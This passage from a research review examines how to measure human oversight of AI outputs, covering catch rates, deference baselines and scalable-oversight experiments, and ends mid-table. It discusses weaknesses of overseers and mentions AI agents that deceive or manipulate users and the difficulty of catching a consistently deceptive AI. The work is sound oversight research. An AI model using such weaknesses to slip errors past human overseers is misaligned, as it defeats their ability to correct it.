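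Neither programming study can give a Brier score, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability. To measure calibration, the experimenter has to ask for a percentage.

A new display can make overseers' confidence less useful for spotting missed errors without changing how many errors they catch. In the controlled experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used an old and a new display to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Judging from the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the old display, their confidence averaged 5.05 out of 7 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a missed error.

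The new display listed the task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent assessed as met, even if that assessment was wrong. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to false confidence. The sample is small, and the rise in confidence on missed errors could be anything from negligible to very large.

People's confidence in their checking may depend more on how they feel about the tool and themselves than on what they checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists who program and found no reliable link between their confidence in their evaluation of AI code and the methods they said they had used. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could manage without it.

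### Which signs of effort tracked success

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded time, typing, eye movements, heart rate and breathing. The table compares tasks in which overseers fixed the hidden defect with tasks in which they did not.

| Sign | Fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
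| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Time had the strongest link with success, but finding the defect may explain part of the difference, since overseers then had to fix it and test the new code. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues avoids this problem because overseers only gave a verdict. Overseers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one. The difference was small with the web-browsing agent, where overseers took 271 seconds for caught errors and 252 for missed ones with the old display, and 230 and 234 with the new one.

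Time spent is also a poor guide when tasks differ. The defect that programmers fixed least often, in 8% of tasks, wrongly merged back-to-back classes. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where they fixed 75% of the defects.

How much overseers checked was less informative than what they checked. The programmers who ran more tests than usual on a task also felt more thorough, but the step record shows that many tests could not have exposed the defect. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, overseers who caught the wrong diagnosis opened about as many readings as those who missed it, but spent longer on each reading that contradicted the aid. Total time can hide such differences. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, overseers who had been told about possible system errors spent about half as long as a control group on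 one level of the information (121 seconds against 234), but longer on its details (74 seconds against 48).

Self-rated thoroughness was useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen programmers each fixed one of two hidden defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. Programmers who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave themselves low ones.

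Eye movements were an unreliable sign of whether overseers fixed the defect. Across all tasks, overseers made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed it, but those same 16 programmers made more. These measures describe how the eyes moved in general, not whether they rested on the faulty line. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

### Recording the steps in a new study

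The experimenter should write down, before the trials begin, what evidence would expose each wrong output. Suppose that in the insurance protocol the AI says a policy covers water damage, but the policy excludes slow leaks and a plumber's report describes one. The record for that case could look like this:

| Step | What counts |
|---|---|
| Looking further | The handler opens any document besides the AI's answer |
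| Checking something relevant | The handler opens the exclusions or a document on the cause of the damage |
| Producing revealing evidence | The handler opens both the slow-leak exclusion and the plumber's report |
| Recognising the error | The handler says afterwards that the exclusion applies |
| Acting on it | The handler rejects the answer |

Putting each document behind a click, as in the capsule simulation, lets researchers see what handlers read, but it may make checking slower than it is at work. The question about reasons should come after the decision and follow right answers as well as wrong ones, or handlers will learn that it signals an error. Anyone who codes free-text messages or tests should do so without knowing whether the handler caught the error.

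Keeping the same log for right outputs shows how much handlers check them and which evidence they mistake for a fault. The study also needs to start with enough errors, because fewer cases reach each later step. In the coding study, overseers had evidence revealing the defect in 35 tasks and recognised it in 30 of them (86%). Even if those tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from 71% to 94%.

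## Adapting the measures to work that overseers cannot do themselves

Most of the measures described so far come from research on tasks that people could at least attempt, and several of them mislead when overseers cannot attempt the task. For example, disagreement with an AI is some evidence that the AI is wrong when it comes from a radiologist looking at an X-ray, but hardly any when it comes from someone who knows no Lojban judging a Lojban sentence.

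### Initial answers that are guesses

Suppose an overseer answers 200 two-choice questions before seeing an AI's answers. The overseer is right on 52% of them and the AI on 75%, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer first right | 78 | 26 |
| Overseer first wrong | 72 | 24 |

RSR is the share of cases in the top right cell in which the overseer keeps their first answer, so it is calculated from only 26 of the 200 questions. Most of those 26 answers are lucky guesses. If the overseer knows some answers for certain and guesses the rest, 52% accuracy means that they know 8 answers and guess the other 192, half of them correctly. On average, they know 2 of the 26 answers and guessed the other 24.

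The overseer cannot tell which guesses are correct, and the AI is right in 72 of the 98 disagreements. With no other evidence, the overseer should therefore always accept the AI's answer, which gives 75% accuracy and an RSR of 0%. An overseer who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% but only 52% accuracy.

von Felten and colleagues describe an RSR of 1 as optimal, but that is a sensible target only for people who have some way of telling that the AI is wrong. In this example, someone who kept the answers they knew and deferred on all their guesses would have an RSR of 8% (2 of 26). Holding on to more guesses would raise RSR and lower accuracy.

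Guessing also makes the hybrid confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues less accurate. In this method, a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI without seeing the AI's answer. If both people are right 52% of the time, the tree is right on about 64% of these questions, 11 points below the AI alone. The tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of Berger and colleagues' 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews that unaided people judged barely better than chance.

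The simplest fix is to stop asking overseers for an initial answer and have them judge the AI's output directly. They check it with whatever tools they would have in practice, then accept or reject it. The catch rate then covers all 50 wrong outputs, and the false-alarm rate covers all 150 right ones. An overseer who rejects at random will have about the same rate on both, so lucky rejections are no longer mistaken for an ability to spot errors.

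Researchers who want to know what checking adds can ask for probabilities instead of answers. Overseers with no idea can then say 50% instead of making a guess that might be counted as a right first answer. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked for probabilities three times: before overseers saw the AI's answer, after they read it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. The first change in probability reflects the influence of the AI's answer, and the second reflects the checking. An overseer who moves from 50% to 75% after reading each answer and stays there after the research is deferring sensibly to the AI but not detecting which of its answers are wrong.

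Their first experiment asked overseers for their judgements only before and after a conversation with the AI. Overseers moved towards the AI's answer by 1.51 on the log-odds scale when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would end at 82% and 69% respectively. The difference suggests that overseers had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although part of it arose because the AI sometimes changed its answer during the conversation. Even so, the typical overseer ended up leaning towards the AI's wrong answers.

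The Brier score measures how accurate such probabilities are. An overseer who gives every answer from a 75% accurate AI a 75% chance of being right scores about 0.19. Only a score below that is evidence that the overseer has learned something about individual questions.

### Beating simple deference

A weak overseer of a strong AI can easily make the final answers worse. The standard of comparison is the deference baseline, the accuracy that comes from accepting every output. In a two-choice task, where rejecting one answer means giving the other,

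final accuracy = AI accuracy + (error prevalence × catch rate) − (AI accuracy × false-alarm rate)

The next table applies this to an overseer who always catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right outputs.

| AI accuracy (deference baseline) | Final accuracy | Difference | Highest false-alarm rate that would match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.5% | +7.5 points | 20% |
| 90% | 87% | −3 points | 6.7% |
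| 99% | 89.7% | −9.3 points | 0.6% |

The overseer is equally good at spotting errors in every row, but checking raises accuracy with the weakest AI and lowers it with the strongest. A study that reported only final accuracy would make this overseer's checking look harmful in the 99% row. But an overseer who accepted everything would match the baseline and stop no errors. A study therefore needs to report both accuracy against the baseline, which shows how much checking raises or lowers accuracy overall, and the catch rate, which shows how much checking protects against errors that would do serious harm.

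People often score below the baseline. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, overseers finished at 71%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and others' 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination typically did worse than the AI.

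An overseer can also beat the baseline without being able to check the AI's work. In the 200-question example, the overseer would reach 76% by answering the eight questions they know and deferring to the AI on the rest, without evaluating any of its outputs. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains some of the gains in the 2022 sandwiching test by Bowman and colleagues. The strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the overseer knows. To rule it out, researchers can use people's unaided answers and stated confidence to calculate the score it would produce, then use that score as a second baseline.

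### How much room people have to improve on the AI

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which people could correct a stronger AI. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI may be deceiving someone. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and used its most common answer. Three to five lay people also answered each question, and the analysis mostly used their majority vote.

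On the 952 questions used for the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better answer would have been right only about 78% of the time. Xu and colleagues tried rules that chose between the two answers based on how confident the AI and the people were. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, or about four more questions.

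Xu and colleagues had planned the study to detect a gain of about 1.6 points, the size found in earlier work. They estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.4 points they observed, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect. The 0.4 points is also slightly inflated, because it comes from the rule that did best on the test questions. The study therefore does not show whether combining the judgements helped. The people were not experts, so specialists might have found more of the AI's mistakes.

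Some of the 8.9% is probably lucky guesses. In one set of transcripts, people answered yes or no to whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. They were right on 42% of the transcripts, and the AI judge was right on 58%. The two disagreed on about 60%, which Xu and colleagues see as a great opportunity for combining them. Those figures imply that people were right and the AI judge wrong on about 22% of the transcripts, but replacing the people with coin tosses would have produced about 21%. Combining the two looks more promising in another set, where an AI tutor tried to manipulate its user, because people were right on 83% of those transcripts, slightly more than the AI judge.

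When so little improvement is possible, the loss measures of Guo and colleagues become unstable, because they divide an overseer's shortfall by the possible gain, which is the most that choosing well could have added to the score. For an overseer who scores one point below the baseline, the total loss is 1.1 if the possible gain is 8.9 points, 3.5 if it is 0.4 points and 6 if it is 0.2 points. On a test of 952 questions, the difference between a possible gain of 0.4 points and one of 0.2 points is two questions. It is better to report the shortfall in percentage points and the possible gain separately, with its own interval.

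Xu and colleagues also tried helping people on 122 questions where the AI was least confident by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI's main answer was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 61% when it was wrong.

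Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. However, those who rejected the AI's wrong suggestions gave the right answer only 29% of the time. Final accuracy counts the other 71% of these rejections as failures, although stopping a wrong output is useful even if the overseer doesn't know the right one. For tasks that overseers cannot do themselves, a study should let them reject an output without supplying a replacement, and score any replacement separately.

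### Outputs that are long and partly wrong

Researchers learn little from whether an overseer accepts or rejects a whole output when that output is a 30-page report or a large change to a program. Nearly every such output contains some mistake, so an overseer who rejects them all has a perfect catch rate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight of advice can also be used for answers on a continuous scale, but that helps with numerical answers, not reports.

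A better method scores each defect by its location. Before the trials, experts record where each defect in an output is, what is wrong and how serious it is. Overseers mark passages and explain what they think is wrong with each. A defect counts as found only if the overseer marks the right place for the right reason. The experimenter then counts the defects found, those missed and the passages falsely flagged.

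Suppose two overseers, F and G, each review the same AI-written report on whether a bridge is safe. The report contains one severe defect, an error in the load calculation that reverses the conclusion, as well as two moderate defects and three minor ones.

| | Overseer F | Overseer G |
|---|---|---|
| Severe defects found | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Moderate defects found | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Minor defects found | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
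| All defects found | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| False flags | 1 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Severity-weighted score (10, 3 and 1 points) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |

If both overseers reject the report, a catch rate based on whole outputs scores them the same. F found twice as many defects as G and raised fewer false flags, but the wrong conclusion would have remained if someone had fixed only the passages F marked. The weighted score favours G, but it depends on the choice of weights, so a study that uses weights should fix them in advance and also publish the separate rows.

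Experts may also disagree about severity. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Of 263 mistakes that people confirmed, the checker rated 76 as more substantive and the human reviewers rated 86 that way. Of the 100 mistakes that received this rating from either the checker or the reviewers, 62 received it from both.

False flags need a different measure from the false-alarm rate, because a report has no fixed number of correct passages that an overseer could wrongly flag. Researchers can divide the text into claims beforehand, count false flags per page, or give the share of flags that are correct. A flag on something missing from the answer key may still be correct, because the experts may have missed a real defect. Someone who does not know who raised the flag should check it, and researchers should add any real defect to the key used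 to score every overseer.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* to test AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers at three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant, with no more than four errors in each altered copy of a paper. The systems also reviewed unaltered copies, and AI judges and automated checks sorted the problems raised in those reviews into real issues, false positives and ambiguous cases.

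Almost every system found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The best system on astrophysics papers found 71% of all errors, but only 47% of those in which the paper misreported a source. Three AI models judged whether each review had identified a planted error. They were unanimous in 93.5% of cases, but Zubeldia and colleagues compared their judgements with a person's on only one paper. The reviewers were AI systems, so the detection rates don't measure how well people find errors, but the same scoring would work for human overseers.

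Planted errors are also needed to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 problems that the checker flagged in 60 papers. Confirming flagged problems could not show how many errors the checker had missed, so the researchers also planted 90 errors, and the checker found 60% of them. Nobody knows whether it finds natural errors at the same rate, but if it does, the 60 papers contain about 440, and the checker missed about 175 of them.

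Omissions are especially hard to record because there is no faulty passage to mark. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the AI systems together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions from the paper. An overseer who could not have written the report is also less able to notice what it lacks. The form should therefore let overseers say that something is missing, and the results should list omissions separately.

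### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All these repairs still need an answer key for at least some outputs, and nobody can provide one for some of the work that people most want to oversee. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as judging whether a large body of experiments shows that a new AI model is safe to deploy.

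Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest two kinds of substitute tasks with known answers. One is a task that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. The other is a research problem that has already been solved, but too recently for the AI to have learned the solution in training. Overseers would judge the AI's attempt as if the problem were still unsolved.

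Results on such substitutes carry over only if errors are about as easy to notice in both kinds of work. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect a difference. AI agents may make mistakes unlike those that human reviewers are used to, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Training on human approval may also remove the errors that people notice and leave mostly those they miss.

The catch rate measured on tasks with answer keys is likely to be too high for tasks without them. A task has an answer key because someone was able to work out the answer, and the features that made this possible, such as a clear question and evidence in one place, probably help overseers too. Solved research problems have the same bias, because the ones that remain unsolved are left out.

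Researchers can partly test the inference on tasks where they know the answers. They could group tasks by how long experts need to verify an output, measure the catch rate on the easier groups, and use it to predict the rate for the hardest group before measuring it. Suppose the catch rate is 80% for outputs that take experts ten minutes to verify, 65% for those that take two hours, and 50% for those that take two days. A steady decline would predict 35% for outputs that take two weeks. If the actual rate is 15%, there is little reason to trust the same trend for outputs that nobody can verify. A correct prediction would be encouraging, but it would not show whether the trend continues beyond the hardest group.

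The catch rate will probably decline as AI systems become stronger, so assuming it stays constant is too optimistic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of oversight methods in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors hidden in code. In that study, every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

A partial answer key can sometimes replace a full one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions too broad for any single expert, where a specialist may be able to rule out only one option. Suppose each question has five options and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. If the AI's answer is wrong, there is a one in four chance that the specialist ruled it out. So if 6% of the AI's answers are ruled out, about 24% must be wrong.

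This gives the deference baseline, 76%, without a full key. The same labels could also be used to score overseers. The 6% of answers known to be wrong are a random sample of all wrong answers, so the share of them that overseers reject estimates the catch rate. If that share is 60% and overseers reject 30% of all answers, the false-alarm rate is about 21%. The estimates fail if specialists tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, because the known errors would then be unusually easy to catch.

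### Language models as stand-ins for overseers

Human overseers are slow and expensive to recruit, so researchers sometimes use a language model in their place. A model can judge the same output afresh under many conditions, while a person would remember having seen it. But the model may not respond as a person would.

In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the false-alarm rate pooled across the five models was 39% when a recommendation came with no account of how it had been checked, and 60% when it came with the most elaborate account. The criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, which means the models' bias toward rejecting grew stronger.

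False alarms rose by 8 and 11 percentage points in two models from Anthropic, and by 21, 22 and 38 points in three open-weight models from other companies. A researcher who used one of these models to predict human behaviour could conclude that such accounts hardly matter or that they are disastrous, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues tested no people on these cases, so nobody knows which model, if any, best predicts how people would respond. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, more elaborate displays made human overseers accept more of the AI's verdicts, the opposite of what happened with these models. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a pilot study with models could clearly have predicted the wrong direction.

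Other comparisons of people and models also give reason for caution. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people and models judge the same claims about COVID-19 after similar exchanges with AI systems. The people and models agreed on 52% to 68% of claims, depending on the set-up. For comparison, two judges who are each right on 75% of true-or-false questions, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on 62.5%. Giving the models human-like personas increased agreement in some conditions, but it also made them more accurate than the people, who were right 70% of the time. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated players of the board game Othello reproduced some patterns in how people talk to an AI assistant but not others.

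*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in situations far from the models' training data. Overseeing work beyond human ability is such a situation. A model standing in for a non-expert must also lack the knowledge the non-expert lacks, but capable models know a good deal of law and medicine. A weaker model may know as little as the person and still make different mistakes.

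Models are more useful for finding faults in the materials, which an experimenter could then correct before recruiting anyone. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the customer reviews were at first not labeled with the restaurant they described. About 60% of the false alarms in that condition included an objection that the evidence could not be matched to a restaurant. Adding labels eliminated this objection and cut the worst affected model's false alarm rate from 96% to 65% with the most elaborate account.

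Before using models for more than this, researchers would have to test people and models on the same outputs. The models would have to miss the same errors as people, not just match their overall accuracy, and the models' catch and false-alarm rates would have to move in the same direction as people's when the display changes.

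## Experiments in which the AI knows more than the overseer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first human experiments in scalable oversight research, with an encouraging result. People who could question an AI chatbot before answering hard four-option questions did better than either the chatbot or unaided people. The chatbot was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, weak by present standards. One task used MMLU, a collection of practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words, and gave people five minutes, which was too short to read the story.

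| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, reasoning first, best-rated of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Overseer questioning the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The experiment was small, with five overseers on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best overseer from each group because their unaided accuracy (84% and 89%) was too high for a non-expert. Overseers also learned the right answer after every question, which is impossible when the question is unsolved, but their accuracy hardly improved from the first half to the second.

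The overseers said they trusted the AI on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it about each option in a separate true-or-false question, in a fresh conversation, to see whether it contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked it for quotations and looked for them in the text. Even with these sensible tactics, they were often wrong when they felt sure. Their combined answer reached the maximum possible confidence on 84 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

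### A simpler explanation

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2025 and suggested that overseers may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. Overseers sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, although longer conversations might be expected to end in better answers if cross-examination had produced the gain. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Overseers who reset the conversation, as they had to do to cross-examine the AI properly, were also less likely to be right. On the story questions, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

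This is weak evidence on its own. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong, so the same pattern could appear even if they cross-examined the AI skilfully. A direct test would check whether the gains came on questions the overseer could not answer alone. The data don't allow this, because overseers answered different questions with and without the AI.

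A rough calculation favors the simpler explanation. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions, and guesses whenever they don't know, knows about 43% of the answers. If they keep those answers and accept the AI's on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they score 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, about five points below the observed score. Both estimates are probably a little high, since people and the AI tend to find the same questions easy. Overseers may therefore have done some real checking, especially on the stories, where they could look up what the AI quoted.

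### Questions that overseers could not answer

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 overseers each answered one two-choice question on each subject. The AI was OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. (One passage of the paper names GPT-4, but an appendix confirms that it was GPT-3.5.) The researchers had tested the AI on every question beforehand, and they gave each overseer three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly. Overseers estimated how likely each option was to be correct, questioned the AI for as long as they liked, then estimated the probabilities again. They could not use the web, but their instructions included the tactics from the 2022 study.

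Questioning the AI raised accuracy from 55% to 71%. The AI alone scored 75%, which was significantly higher (*p* = 0.007).

A mathematical model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, helps to explain why this result differs from the one in 2022. It treats what the person and the AI know about a question as two sets of clues, which may overlap. If they share no clues, the model implies that the best accuracy they could reach together on two-choice questions is

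best accuracy = Φ(√(z(overseer's accuracy)² + z(AI's accuracy)²))

Here z is the conversion used for d′, and Φ converts the result back into a percentage. Two sources that are each right 70% of the time could reach 77% together. A source that is right 55% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time could reach only 75.4%. Bowman and colleagues' overseers could gain a lot by combining their knowledge with the AI's. Recchia and colleagues' overseers had almost nothing to add, so they could have clearly beaten the AI only by finding its mistakes.

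The 2024 review by Vaccaro and others fits this explanation. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with an AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but did better than either alone when the person was better.

People can also do worse than the AI because they rely on it too little. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and those who worked with GPT-4o still did worse than GPT-4o alone.

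Recchia and colleagues' overseers did not have that problem. Their belief in the AI's answer rose by 1.51 log-odds when its prior answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who knew that the AI was right 75% of the time, but couldn't tell which answers were right, would move from even odds by 1.10 log-odds every time.

### Arguments for both answers

Before talking to the AI, half of the overseers read two arguments it had written, one for each option. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

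The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, but they made overseers more cautious. Belief in the AI's answer rose by 1.07 log-odds among overseers who read the arguments and by 1.60 among those who did not.

On the questions that the AI had got wrong, overseers who had read both arguments were more accurate (*p* < 0.001). With about 96 such questions in each group, a *p*-value that small implies a gap of more than 20 percentage points. These were a quarter of all questions, so such a gap would add between five and six points to overall accuracy. The groups' overall accuracy differed by only about four points, so the arguments may have slightly lowered accuracy where the AI was right, but by much less than they raised it where the AI was wrong. If so, the arguments made overseers better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong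 ones.

But this analysis was exploratory, and a planned test did not support its result. If the arguments had improved discrimination, they should have widened the gap between how far overseers moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues found no sign of this (*p* = 0.48). The group that read the arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities, by Brier score. Deferring confidently to the AI improves this score when the AI is right three times out of four, and this group deferred less.

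### Catches that were not catches

Overseers correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong beforehand, an apparent catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the other questions, so the false-alarm rate was about 18%. Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations to find out how the overseers had reached the right answers.

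| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The overseer drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information | 40 |
| The AI supported the right answer throughout | 20 |
| The overseer learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The overseer seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The overseer already knew the answer or asked an outside source | 2 |

In 20 of the conversations, the AI supported the right answer, so there was no wrong answer to catch. Leaving these out lowers the catch rate to 30% (52 of 172) and lowers d′ from about 0.6 to 0.4. For comparison, the education experts who checked planted errors for Dong and colleagues had a d′ of about 1.1.

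Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because Recchia and colleagues examined only the apparent successes in this way. In some of the other 120 conversations, the AI may have argued for the right answer to a question it had previously got wrong, and failed to convince the overseer. That would be recorded as a missed error, although it was a false alarm. The AI may also have argued for a wrong answer to a question it had previously got right, and an overseer who believed it would then count as having raised a false alarm.

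The 40 conversations in the first row are the best evidence of real checking, but they too lack a comparison with conversations in which GPT-3.5 starts from the right answer. GPT-3.5 may also contradict itself in those, and overseers may then abandon the right answer. Knowing how often this happened would show whether contradictions helped people spot errors or just made them doubt the AI in general. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

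In the imitation test that decided overseers' bonuses, GPT-3.5 answered 72 new questions. It scored 75% by itself and 84.9% when it imitated the most successful overseer, who had held unusually long conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the longer conversations helped by giving the AI more chances to reconsider. If so, the method improves the AI's answers without making the overseer better at judging them.

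### Twenty minutes with a search engine

The second experiment used fixed written answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered each question once and explained its reasoning, and 75% of its answers were right. The 106 overseers were freelancers in the UK who had already done a short trial of the task. They worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They could not use other AI systems. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

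In one question, GPT-4 had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* because it took *krixa* to mean "scream". The list of suggested checks included looking up both words, along with several less useful steps.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% |
| Overseers with the AI's answer | 74% |
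| Overseers with the AI's answer and the list | 73% |
| Ten people with web search and no AI | 73% |

The list did not help. Overseers who had it became as confident in wrong answers as the others did, but less confident in right ones. The list's quality may be one reason, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 overseers, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, after Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and offered $15 for each right answer.

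Overseers who saw only the AI's answer had similar scores, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. They must have tended to get the same questions right and wrong, which would happen if most of them accepted most of the AI's answers.

### Why checking strengthened wrong beliefs

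Overseers were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when they had money at stake. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. They suggest that overseers became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

The funeral question shows how this could happen. Both translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and the list included checking that they were correct. Confirming this would make the AI look reliable, but it would not help anyone choose between *klaku* and *krixa*. The instructions in the first wave may have encouraged such checks, since overseers with time left were to verify any claims in the AI's answer that they had not yet looked into. The second wave dropped this rule, but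 confidence in wrong answers still rose.

People can become more confident in a wrong answer without being biased, because the evidence available on hard questions can mislead even a fair-minded reader. To tell bias from misleading evidence, an experimenter needs people who research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

The ten people without AI help allow a rough version of this comparison. They averaged 73%, nearly as good as the AI's 75%. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, ideal use of both sources would reach 82% by the formula above. Overseers with both sources finished at 74%, as we would expect if the AI's answer steered their research so that they never really had two separate opinions to compare.

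The comparison is far from conclusive. People and the AI probably found some of the same questions hard, which would put the ideal below 82%. The ten were also a separate group, not a random sample of the same overseers, and their scores varied widely. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others, at 50% and 58%, did worse than nearly all of them. Seeing the AI's answers may therefore have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

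*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence. This fact-checking study compared people's accuracy with and without AI help on statements about which the AI was not very confident. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw it with the AI's evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help (*p* < 0.001), so the wrong verdicts led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

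One remedy is to have overseers do their research before they see the AI's answer. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to research first or read the answer first, then comparing how often each group catches the AI's errors on the same questions. But hiding the answer doesn't help if overseers can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an overseer judging whether an AI is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The overseer knows before starting that the AI will say it is aligned.

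Xu and colleagues tried giving people only parts of a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, gave a person the ones it was least sure of, and then put together a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on story questions but fell by 42 on graduate-level science, with only a handful of questions in each group. These results did not match the pattern seen when people were shown the AI's two most likely answers, where accuracy rose much more on questions the AI had already got right than on those it had got wrong.

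GPT-5-mini did not improve on transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. If the transcript was about gardening, for instance, it produced questions about gardening. None of its questions were about whether the AI in the transcript was behaving suspiciously.

### When overseers have knowledge of their own

Overseers did much better in a trivia competition run by Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). The 23 participants were experienced players, in nine teams. On each question, a team agreed on a first answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The 16 AI systems used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Command-R, often in combination.

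Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random. Teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which is higher than the 77.6% a team would have scored by choosing a correct AI teammate whenever at least one of the two was right.

Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9% and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%. These low rates depend heavily on which cases are in the denominator.

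| | Rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance:** the team was first wrong and did not adopt an available right answer | 3.9% | 998 |
| One AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 64.5% | 31 |
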